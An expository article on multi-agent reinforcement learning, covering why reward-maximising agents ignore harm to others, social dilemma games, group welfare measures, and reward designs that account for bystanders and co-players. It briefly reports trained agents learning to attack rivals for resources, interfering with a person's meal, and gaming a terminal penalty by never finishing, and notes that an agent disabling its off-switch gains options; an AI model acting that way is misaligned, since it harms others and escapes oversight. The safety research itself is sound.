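# Modelling the Effects of Actions on Other Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

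## Why a reward-maximising agent ignores its effects on others

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores what has just happened to it. Self-driving cars from rival manufacturers would be agents in this sense, and so would trading programs in the same market. Each agent's actions change the rewards the others can get. But standard learning methods train each agent only to collect as much of its own reward as possible, so it does not take its effects on the others into account. Methods that do consider those effects have to add something to the standard ones.

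### Reward, return and value

At each step t, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation oₜ, picks an action aₜ, and gets a reward rₜ. Its policy, π(a | o), gives the probability of each action a for each observation o. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning adjusts its parameters θ to make actions with better results more probable.

An action that earns nothing now may earn a lot later, so the agent maximises its return, the discounted sum of rewards over time:

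Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from situation s if it keeps to its current policy. Its close relative Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. Some methods learn Q directly. In Q-learning, which Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for beginners, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

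Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available in that state, and α is a small step size. The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate of the action's value and its previous estimate.

Many of the agents in this field use actor-critic learning instead. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate of V, and it supplies a yardstick for the actor. After each action the agent computes an advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected. In its simplest form this is

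Aₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The update then moves θ in the direction Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. This makes the action more likely if its advantage Aₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the actor-critic method used in several of the experiments below, also limits how far a single update can change the policy.

Adding a quantity that does not depend on the chosen action to the advantage leaves the expected update unchanged. The probabilities of all actions sum to one, so a push that is equal for every action cancels out. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) explains that, for agents that care about others, a term for other agents' welfare therefore changes what the policy learns only to the extent that it varies with the agent's own action. Benefits that the others would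 have received whatever the agent did have no effect on the expected update.

### Several agents, one reward each

The usual mathematical model for several agents is the Markov game. It has a set of states and N players. At each step every player sees its own, often partial, view of the state and picks an action. The joint action of all players, together with the current state, fixes the probabilities of the next state. It also fixes N separate rewards, one per player. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, write player i's objective as

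Vᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, a¹ₜ, …, aᴺₜ) ]

where E means the average over everything that chance and the policies may produce. The actions of all N players appear inside the bracket. The reward of any player other than i does not. Other agents enter i's objective as causes of what happens to i, and in no other way.

Suppose actions a and b bring agent i the same immediate reward and the same expected future reward, but b makes agent j lose a hundred points. Then Qᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, b), and i learns no preference between them. If b also gives i a hundredth of a point more, i learns to prefer b, however much j loses, because j's loss does not enter any quantity that i computes.

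In the setting Amato covers, all agents receive one joint reward, so an action that hurts a teammate also lowers the actor's own score. If each agent has its own reward instead, harm to others counts only if it lowers the reward of the agent that caused it.

Sometimes it does come back. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest game in which to see this. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

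| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In a single round, defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both players therefore defect and get −2 each, although they would have got −1 each if both had cooperated.

When the game repeats without end, a partner who plays tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move. If the player defects once, the player gains 1 point and the partner loses 2. In the next round the partner defects while the player cooperates, so the player gets −3 instead of −1. The player's net gain is 1 − 2γ, where γ is the discount factor, so defecting raises the player's return only if γ is below one half. The partner's loss affects the player's return only through this discounted retaliation. Against a partner who never retaliates,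 defecting raises the player's return at every γ.

So a far-sighted agent could in principle learn to cooperate with a retaliating partner. Ordinary learners mostly fail to get there. Foerster and colleagues define a naive learner as an agent that repeatedly adjusts its own parameters to raise its own return, with the other player's parameters taken as given:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The gradient is taken with respect to θ₁ alone, and δ is the step size. When two such learners played the repeated game, they usually ended in mutual defection, each with a reward of about −2 per step. Each treated the other as a fixed part of the environment, and two players that start with random policies give each other little retaliation to learn from.

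An agent that is indifferent to others can also learn to harm them when doing so increases its own reward. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which two agents collected apples in a grid world. Either agent could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other after two hits. Firing brought no reward or penalty in itself. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and removal lasted long, because the remaining agent then had the apples to itself. They fired less when apples were plentiful.

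### The games

Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to apply the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma to games with many steps, where cooperation is a policy rather than a single action. Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to N players. With policies divided into cooperating and defecting ones, a game is a sequential social dilemma if a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors, if cooperators do better when everyone cooperates than when defectors exploit them, and if there is at least one temptation to defect. The temptation may be greed, where defecting brings more reward than cooperating when most others cooperate, or fear, where it does so when few others cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both. In all these games, the behaviour that is best for each agent individually leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would.

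*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) describes Coins, a game in which two players move around a 5 × 5 board where coins in either player's colour appear from time to time. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) treats these rules as canonical. The group does best if both players take only their own colour, but a selfish agent still gains 1 point from a mismatched coin, and the 2-point loss reduces only the other player's reward. Selfish training therefore produced agents that took every coin they could. If each player takes n coins and half are the wrong colour, each gains n points from its own coins and loses 2 × n/2 from the other player's, for a net score of zero. Lerer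 and Peysakhovich measured about 2 points per player for selfish pairs and 68 for cooperative ones.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) devised **Escape Room** in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. It is a game for N agents, M of whom must pull a lever at the same moment to open a door. In the version that Mohamed and colleagues use, each agent chooses at every step to stay, go to the lever or go to the door. An agent that pulls the lever gets a reward of −1. If at least M agents pull together, every agent at the door gets a reward of 10. Each play of the game, called an episode, lasts at most five steps.

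With five agents and M = 3, the group does best by sending exactly three agents to the lever and two to the door, which earns 2 × 10 − 3 × 1 = 17 points. In general, the optimum is 10(N − M) − M. If nobody else pulls the lever, an agent that pulls it loses 1 point and opens nothing. If two others pull, the agent's own pull opens the door and gives 10 points to each of the two agents waiting there, but the agent still loses 1 point. Staying put earns it 0 in both cases. At any step, pulling therefore leaves an agent 1 point worse off, and the 20 points it can release go to others. Selfish learners never learn to pull the lever, and they earn 0.

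The numbers depend on the version. *IQ-Flow* (2023) uses five agents and needs only two at the lever, so three can leave and the optimum is 28. Yang and colleagues deduct 1 point for any change of position, so agents that rush to a closed door finish below zero. Their independent learners either rushed to the closed door or stayed where they started, while the optimum was 9 for two agents and 8 for three.

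In Cleanup, agents collect apples worth 1 point each from an orchard, but the apples grow only if a river some distance away stays clean. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water, and the rate of apple growth falls steadily to zero as the waste builds up. Each episode starts with 40% of the water already covered. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but this earns nothing and takes it away from the orchard. Economists call this a public goods dilemma, because someone must give up reward to provide a benefit that everyone can enjoy.

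In **Harvest**, each apple is also worth 1 point, and the chance of regrowth depends on how many apples are nearby. Hughes and colleagues gave an empty spot a 5% chance of regrowing an apple at each step if three or more apples are nearby, 2% if there are two, and 0.5% if there is one. If there are none, the spot stays empty for the rest of the episode. The agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains 1 point and destroys the patch for everyone. This is a commons dilemma, in which agents are tempted to take too much of a shared resource.

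In Harvest, an agent also bears part of the harm it causes. Suppose that leaving an apple would yield k more apples, shared equally among seven agents. An agent that leaves the apple can expect k/7 apples later, against 1 apple now. Because it counts only its own seventh of the loss, it gains from restraint only when k is above 7 and no one else eats the apple first, whereas the group gains whenever k is above 1.

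In both of Hughes and colleagues' apple games, an agent can also fire a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits. Many later papers keep this beam, and some call the games Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) helps separate failures caused by the reward from failures caused by poor learning. Guo and colleagues trained the same PPO learners twice in each environment, once with individual rewards and once with a common reward that all agents shared. Under the common reward, the mean return rose from 39 to 164 in Coins, from 67 to 420 in an open-field version of Harvest, and from 0 to 970 in Cleanup. The learners were able to find the productive behaviour, but individual rewards gave them no incentive to look for it, since, as Guo and colleagues put it, each agent alone gains from its actions while all share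 the social cost. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, compare the standard learner to the rational actor of classical economics, who runs into the same dilemmas for the same reason.

### Measuring how the whole group fares

An agent's own return does not measure its effects on other agents, so researchers also score the group. The most common score is the collective return, which is the sum of all agents' returns. It increases with total production, however that production is distributed. The lowest individual return shows how the worst-off agent is doing, which the sum does not reveal, but it changes only when that agent's return changes.

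Nash welfare combines production and balance in one number. Mohamed and colleagues compute it as

NW = exp( (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + max(Rᵢ + c, 0)) ) − 1

where Rᵢ is agent i's return averaged over many episodes and c is a shift that keeps small negative returns in range. They set c to 5 in Escape Room and to 0 in the other games. Apart from the added 1, this is a geometric mean, which for a fixed total is largest when all shares are equal.

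Four agents with returns of 10, 10, 10 and 10 have the same collective return, 40, as four agents with 40, 0, 0 and 0. With c = 0, the first group's Nash welfare is exp(log 11) − 1 = 10. For the second group, the average of the logarithms is (log 41)/4, about 0.93, so the Nash welfare is about 1.5. Hughes and colleagues use a separate equality score, which is one minus the Gini coefficient that economists apply to incomes. This score is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, but it would also be 1 for four agents with a return of 1 each.

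In five-agent Escape Room the measures pull apart in an instructive way:

| Outcome | Average returns | Collective return | Lowest return | Nash welfare (c = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pulls | 0 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Same three always pull | −1, −1, −1, 10, 10 | 17 | −1 | 7.0 |
| All take equal turns | 3.4 for everyone | 17 | 3.4 | 8.4 |

The second and third rows are equally good by collective return. The second is worse than doing nothing by lowest return, since the same three agents lose reward in every episode and never leave. Turn-taking is visible only when returns are averaged over episodes, because some agent has to lose in any single episode. Trained agents also show a gap between collective return and how evenly it is shared. One of Mohamed and colleagues' Cleanup groups produced 1,530 apples, roughly 300 per agent, but its Nash welfare was only 70. Two of the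 five agents did nearly all the cleaning, and the poorest agent earned nothing.

### Four problems in one

Getting an agent to take others into account requires four steps, and a method can succeed at one and fail at the next. The agent must predict what others will do and estimate how they fare as a result. Their welfare must then be weighted against the agent's own, and the learning rule must use that weighting, or the agent's behaviour will not change.

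Escape Room shows how the jobs depend on each other. Put one of the five agents at the lever, with two others waiting at the door. Let p be the probability that the remaining two agents pull, which is the prediction. If they do, this agent's pull gives the two at the door 10 points each, so the average gain across its four co-players is 20/4 = 5. That is the estimate of how they fare. Let w be the weight the agent puts on that average. Pulling costs 1, so it is worthwhile only if

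5pw > 1

If the agent is certain that the other two will pull, any w above 0.2 makes pulling worthwhile. When p is 0.1, w has to exceed 2, and when p is zero, no value of w is enough. Five agents that care strongly about each other may therefore all stay where they are, each correctly predicting that the rest will too. An agent that has never seen the door open may also assign no value to the open door, in which case raising p or w won't make it pull.

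Mohamed and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between cognitive empathy, which is working out how another is doing, and motivational empathy, which is the drive to act on it. Most earlier methods with a social preference, a term in the agent's objective that depends on how others are doing, handled only motivational empathy. The simulator gave each agent the others' rewards, so agents didn't need to estimate how others were doing.

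In actor-critic learning, a designer can add the social term to the reward, in which case the critic also learns to predict it. Alternatively, the designer can add it to the coefficient that weights each policy update, which leaves the reward and the critic unchanged. A given preference may work with one method and fail with the other.

### Those who are not in the game

All of these games share a convenient feature: everyone who can suffer is also a player. A co-player is another agent acting in the same environment, whether it is still learning or follows a fixed policy. It has a reward that one can add to a sum or try to infer. It can also hit back, by defecting in its turn or firing the fining beam, and this gives harm a route back into the return of the agent that caused it. (Co-players that keep learning also make training unstable, because the environment shifts under every agent.)

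Outside such games, an action can also affect people who take no part in training. A bystander, or third party, is anyone whom an agent's action affects and whose interests are not in that agent's reward. By that definition a selfish agent's co-players are third parties too, but a bystander who is absent from training is much harder to protect. Suppose that Cleanup's river flowed on to a village, and that the quickest way to clear waste was to push it downstream. The villagers have no policy, so they cannot retaliate during training, and no agent learns to expect retaliation. They also have no reward function in the game, so giving all agents a common reward would not help them, and might make things worse by getting the river cleared faster. Collective return, lowest return and Nash welfare would all indicate success, since each covers only agents 1 to N. Safety researchers study such damage,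 which a task's reward neither requires nor penalises, as side effects.

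## Rewards that count what happens to others

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. If the designer rewards only the delivery of the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses this example to explain why side effects are hard to prevent. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible accident.

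Penalising all change does not work either, because an agent that loses reward whenever the room differs from its initial state would also try to stop other people from changing it. Besides, some side effects are welcome. Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities". In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. To avoid negative externalities, an agent would have to know how its actions affect other people. Several well-known methods for limiting side effects are designed to work without that knowledge.

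### Protecting the agent's own options

A broken vase gets in the way of every later task that involves the vase. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a penalty on this observation, which they call attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for some other goal that the agent might have had. For each one the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best return it could still get on that goal after taking action a. Its reward becomes

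R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ is the action of doing nothing and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent loses reward when an action changes its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, compared with standing still. Increases count as well as decreases, because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew 30 random reward functions and found that five were enough. They tested the method in five gridworlds, which are small, board-like environments. In one, a person paces across the agent's route, and contact removes the person from the board. An ordinary Q-learner walked into the person, while an agent with the penalty went around. The penalty formula doesn't include the person's interests. Contact was penalized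 because it ruled out every future state with the person still on the board, which changed the agent's Q-values.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave the agent a bonus for remaining able to do other tasks later:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ*(s)

Each future task i consists of reaching some goal state. F(i) is the task's probability, and Vᵢ*(s) is the discounted value of reaching that goal from s by the quickest route. The factor D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Krakovna and colleagues set β to the highest value at which the agent still completed its current task.

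This bonus can make an agent treat a person worse. In a gridworld version of a sushi restaurant, a dish travels along a conveyor belt to a person who eats it. Once the person has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer do any task that involves it, so the agent with the bonus took the dish off the belt in every episode, while an agent with no bonus left it alone. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent's state with the one it would have reached by following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. In an environment without chance events, the agent gets min(Vᵢ*(s), Vᵢ*(s′)) for each task i, where s′ is the baseline state, so it gains nothing from saving a dish that the person would have eaten anyway. With this change, the agent left the sushi alone and still avoided breaking a vase or trapping a box in a corner. A neural-network approximation was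 less reliable. It interfered with the sushi 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 without the baseline, and still trapped the box in about a fifth of episodes.

Both methods protect other people only when harming them also affects what the agent can do later. For example, a delivery robot might park a trolley across a wheelchair ramp. The robot can push the trolley away in a few steps, so it loses almost none of its own options, but someone in a wheelchair cannot get into the building.

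### Be Considerate

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) bases the reward on the returns that others can expect instead of the agent's own future options. Only one agent learns. The others follow fixed policies and act after the learner has finished. For example, students might use a shared kitchen after a robot has cooked in it. The learner does not need to know how many others there are. It has a finite set of value functions V, each giving the return that someone could expect from a given state, and a probability P(V) for each. A value function may represent one person, one guess about what a person wants, or a whole group. The learner's reward could therefore include villagers downstream of the river in Cleanup, even though they have no policy in the game.

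While the task continues, the learner receives α₁r₁(s, a, s′), where r₁ is its own reward. On the step that ends the task, it receives

α₁r₁(s, a, s′) + γα₂F(s′)

where F(s′) scores the state it leaves behind for the others. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. With α₂ = 0 the agent is selfish, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores its own reward. They propose three versions of F. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues' 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate* also has a formula for a fourth, which takes the place of α₂F and gives each other agent i its own coefficient αᵢ:

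| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected return | Σ P(V) · V(s′) |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0 |
| No negative change | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) |
| Worst-off agent | minᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′) |

Here s₀ is the initial state, and Vᵢⱼ is the j-th guess about agent i's value function.

The worst case and the worst-off agent are easy to confuse. Suppose Ann's return will be 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, while Ben's will certainly be 3. Under the worst-case rule, only Ann's −20 counts, however unlikely it is. The worst-off-agent rule first averages over the uncertainty about each person, which gives 7 for Ann and 3 for Ben, and then uses only the lower score, Ben's. When returns are positive, giving an agent a higher coefficient can, oddly, remove that agent from the reward. Raising Ben's coefficient from 1 to 3 turns his 3 into a 9, so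 Ann now has the lowest score and only hers counts. When returns are negative, as in most of the paper's gridworlds, a higher coefficient lowers an agent's score and so makes that agent more likely to determine the reward.

A choice between three routes shows how expected return differs from no negative change. A shortcut gives the agent 10 and a bystander −8. A detour gives the agent 7 and leaves the bystander unaffected. On the third route, the agent stops to help, and gets 6 while the bystander gets 5. Let α₁ and γ be 1, let w be the bystander's weight α₂, and let the bystander's return from the initial state be 0.

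| Option | Agent | Bystander | Score under expected return | Score under no negative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −8 | 10 − 8w | 10 − 8w |
| Detour | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Help | 6 | +5 | 6 + 5w | 6 |

If only the shortcut and the detour are available, the agent takes the detour when 7 exceeds 10 − 8w, that is, when w exceeds 3/8. With all three options and w = 1, the expected-return scores for the shortcut, the detour and helping are 2, 7 and 11, so the agent helps. The no-negative-change scores are 2, 7 and 6, so the agent takes the detour, because the bystander's gain earns it nothing. With all three options, an agent that follows expected return doesn't take the detour at any weight. It switches from the shortcut straight to helping when w passes 4/13, or about 0.31.

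Helping looks better here, but it relies on the agent being right about what the bystander wants. If the supposed help leaves the bystander 5 points worse off, the expected-return agent gives up a point and harms the bystander, while the no-negative-change agent still takes the detour.

Suppose the shortcut has only a one-in-four chance of hurting anyone. The expected loss is then 2 instead of 8, and an expected-return agent choosing between the shortcut and the detour takes the detour only if w is above 3/2. Under the worst-case rule, the threshold stays at 3/8.

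The rules also differ on whether one person's gain can offset another's loss. Suppose one bystander gains 20 from an action and another loses 8, and each has probability 1/2 in the learner's distribution. The expected-return bonus is 6, but under the "no negative change" rule the bonus is −4, because the gain counts as zero. This rule no longer protects the second bystander if the designer represents both people by a single value function, which would show a net gain of 12.

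### An incentive never to finish

The learner receives F only when its task ends. If F is negative, as it could be after the learner has made a mess for others, the learner can avoid the penalty by never finishing. For example, an agent that gets −1 per step with γ = 0.99 gets a discounted total of −100 if it wanders forever, so wandering is better than finishing at once if α₂F is below −100.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if γ = 1, the agent's own reward is negative at every step, and some policy is sure to finish. Every optimal policy under the expected-return rule then finishes with probability 1. A policy with any chance of going on forever has a value of minus infinity, because its negative rewards would accumulate without end, whereas a policy that is sure to finish has a finite value. The proposition does not cover the many reinforcement learning systems that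 use a discount factor below 1 or give positive rewards along the way.

### What considerate agents did in gridworlds

Alamdari and colleagues compared their expected-return rule with a selfish agent and with an agent that counted its own future tasks, in the style of Krakovna and colleagues but without a baseline policy. In a kitchen gridworld, a robot cooks first and another agent cooks afterwards. The table shows how many extra steps each of them needed, robot first:

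| Robot's added reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, fails | 0, fails | 0, fails | 0, 0 |
| Own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, fails | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Others' expected return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the selfish robot leaves the fridge open and spoils the food. Considering its own future cooking is enough to make the robot close the door. In Peanut, the next cook has an allergy and the robot doesn't. A robot that considers its own future wipes the kitchen down, which takes one step but leaves it unsafe for the next cook. Only the robot that uses the other cook's value function spends two steps disinfecting it. In Salt, the tall robot puts the salt back on a top shelf that is convenient for itself, and the shorter cook needs an extra step to get it. In Cookies, the robot actively helps the next cook by turning on an oven it has no use for,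 which saves that cook two steps.

The doll experiment shows the differences between the rules more clearly. Six agents enter a room one after another to play with a doll, and the learner decides where to leave it. Under expected return, the learner left the doll near the majority, and under the worst-case rule it minimized the doll's distance from the furthest agent. Under no negative change, it put the doll back where it had found it, because leaving it anywhere else would have made things harder for one of the others. The agent that considered its own future tasks left the doll at its own door.

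Giving each agent its own weight in the learner's reward can shift burdens onto others. In one gridworld, the shortest path to the exit crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. The learner gave itself and agent 3 a weight of 1. It walked through the garden when agent 2's weight was 0 and around it when the weight was 1. At a weight of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the longer path. Keeping agent 3 out spares agent 2 another 20-point loss, worth 200 points to the learner at that weight.

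In another experiment, the learner's reward depended on how many other agents could still carry out a task, rather than on their returns. This is related to empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Five agents might later need a key to fetch a package, but not all of them could enter every room. With α₂ = 1, the learner dropped the key in the nearest room, which 40% of them could enter. With α₂ = 5, it carried the key farther, to a room that 80% could enter, and with α₂ = 25, it went as far as the common area, where all of them could reach the key.

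All of these experiments have the others act afterwards. For agents that act at the same time, the 2021 preprint adds the others' expected rewards at every step:

r(s, a, s′) = α₁r₁(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(rᵢⱼ) · rᵢⱼ(s, a, s′)

where rᵢⱼ is the j-th guess about agent i's reward function. The other agents still follow fixed policies. The preprint tests this in a crafting game in which two agents each have to make a box, and both need the only key to the factory:

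| Weight on the other agent | Learner's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A selfish learner leaves with the key, so the other agent never makes its box. Returning the key loses the learner 1 point and leaves the other agent 90 points better off, so a weight of 1/90 on the other agent's reward is enough to make the learner return it. With a weight above 1, the learner lets the other agent use the key first. The learner then loses 8 points and the other agent gains 8, so their total stays the same.

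Giving more weight to others' rewards can also lower the total reward. In a version of the game where the learner goes first and may carry materials to the factory for the next agent, a learner with large weights on others' rewards did so even though it lost more than the next agent gained. This can happen when α₂ is larger than α₁, because the learner will then give up more than one point of its own for another agent to gain one.

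### Harm through what people believe

An action can hurt someone without damaging anything that person uses. If a robot moves the plates to a different cupboard, the plates are intact, but the next person who wants one looks in the wrong place. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses that term for unrequested changes to what others know or believe. An agent may create a false belief or leave someone ignorant, and even a true belief can do harm.

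Klassen and colleagues extended the *Be Considerate* reward to people who cannot see everything. A person with a limited view chooses actions based on past observations, so the value of a state depends on what that person has seen. They therefore replaced V(s′) with V(h, s′), where h is the history of the person's observations.

They compared the resulting robot with a selfish one and with a considerate robot that assumed the human could see everything. In one experiment, the human could not see that the floor was wet, and a warning sign stood on the robot's shortest route. Both comparison robots knocked the sign over, and the human slipped and lost 10 points. The robot that took the human's limited view into account walked around the sign and lost 2 points. In another experiment, a cupboard held expired food. The comparison robots left the door open, so the human correctly learned that there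 was food inside, ate it and fell ill, losing 8 points in all. The robot that took the human's observations into account closed the door.

This reward penalises a robot's deception only if it lowers the deceived person's return. Penalising the deception itself would require an explicit model of what the person believes.

### Social preferences among learning agents

*Be Considerate* has a single learner among agents with fixed policies. In the games of the previous section all the players learn, and researchers have mostly used simpler terms, borrowed from economics and psychology. A prosocial reward is a weighted sum:

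uᵢ = α · rᵢ + (1 − α) · r_other

Wei and colleagues take this form from Peysakhovich and Lerer, who proved that it makes learners more likely to settle on the good outcome in the Stag Hunt. In that game, two hunters do best by cooperating but risk going hungry if only one of them tries. In Coins, taking a mismatched coin reduces the other player's reward by twice what the taker gains. A prosocial player therefore prefers to leave the coin alone when its weight on itself, α, is below 2/3, which makes α − 2(1 − α) negative.

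Social value orientation is the name psychologists give to how a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's. In its usual linear form, it lets the two weights vary separately:

uᵢ = α · rᵢ + β · r_other

The agent is selfish when β = 0 and prefers the other agent to do badly when β is negative. A prosocial reward is the special case where the weights are positive and add up to one. McKee and colleagues gave agents in a population different preferences over how reward was distributed between themselves and the group.

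A weighted sum takes no account of who is ahead. Inequity aversion does. Hughes and colleagues adapted it from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (αᵢ/(N−1)) Σ_{j≠i} max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ/(N−1)) Σ_{j≠i} max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The α term, a rough model of envy, lowers an agent's utility when others have more than it does. The β term, a rough model of guilt, lowers it when others have less. Since agents in Cleanup or Harvest pick apples at different moments, a comparison at any single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals that fade over time:

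eⱼᵗ = γλeⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ

Here λ sets how fast old rewards fade, and every agent can see every other agent's total.

Guilt and envy worked in different games. In Cleanup, guilt raised the collective return and envy did not. Guilt gave agents that collected more apples than the others a reason to clean, but it worked only if enough agents had it. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly even when all five agents had it, while a single envious agent helped a lot by fining agents that took too much. Both terms also produce a penalty soon after an agent overharvests, because that agent pulls ahead at once, even though the damage appears much later.

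Inequity aversion is still a poor substitute for concern about harm. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If the two payoffs in the three-route example are the totals that the agent compares, then at β = 0.05 the shortcut scores 10 − 0.05 × 18 = 9.1, the detour 6.65 and helping 5.95. The agent therefore takes the shortcut, and would help only if β were above 4/17, about 0.24.

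Envy can even make hurting the bystander an advantage in itself. Suppose the bystander's total is already 30. After the shortcut, the agent has 10 and the bystander 22, so envy takes off 5 × 12 = 60 points. After the detour, the agent has 7 and the bystander 30, so envy takes off 5 × 23 = 115 points.

### Combining altruism and fairness

Wei and colleagues tried to combine the prosocial agent's interest in other agents' rewards with the inequity-averse agent's interest in equality. Their paper carries the header of a 2022 conference but appeared online in July 2026, so its comparisons are with older methods. For positive returns R, their utility is

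uᵢ = (Σⱼ wⱼ Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In the two-player games that provide their main results, the agent gives its own return the weight α and the other player's return the weight 1 − α. The coefficient ρ, which is at most 1, controls fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, low returns count for more, and as ρ goes to minus infinity only the lowest return matters. (Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as the case without fairness, but in their formula that case is ρ = 1.)

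With equal weights and ρ = 1, returns of (10, 0) and (5, 5) both score 5. At ρ = 0.2, (5, 5) still scores 5, but (10, 0) scores only 10 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.31.

The agents use actor-critic learning, and Wei and colleagues replaced the return with this utility in both the policy update and the critic's target. Because they apply the formula to returns rather than past rewards, an agent considers how its action will affect everyone's future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents react to the rewards everyone has already collected.

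In Cleanup, they trained pairs of agents with α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, ten times for each method. They made the game harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time.

| Method | Reward per step, both agents | Equality of reward | Share of steps spent cleaning, summed | Equality of cleaning | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
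| Average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |

Agents trained on average reward each received the mean of both rewards, so they had an incentive to increase the total, and they cleaned almost as much as the altruistic and fair pairs. But one agent did all the cleaning while the other collected nearly all the apples, and the pair ended up with about 40% less. When the beam worked every time, the advantage shrank, with both agents cleaning in six of ten runs, compared with three for inequity aversion.

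Wei and colleagues then varied the coefficients one at a time. As the agents put less weight on themselves, they cleaned more and shared the cleaning more evenly, until equality in both rewards and work collapsed at very low values of α. Lowering ρ made rewards and work more equal without changing the total amount of cleaning. In Harvest, the combined agents earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for average reward and 0.43 for inequity aversion, though this result comes from a single random seed. Altruism accounted for most of the gain in Harvest, and in groups of five, moving ρ from 1 to −1 made no clear difference.

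The evidence is encouraging but narrow, because the main results come from groups of two and Wei and colleagues searched for good coefficients in each game. They also report that rewards that an agent cannot influence add noise and slow its learning, and that their agents tend not to punish free riders.

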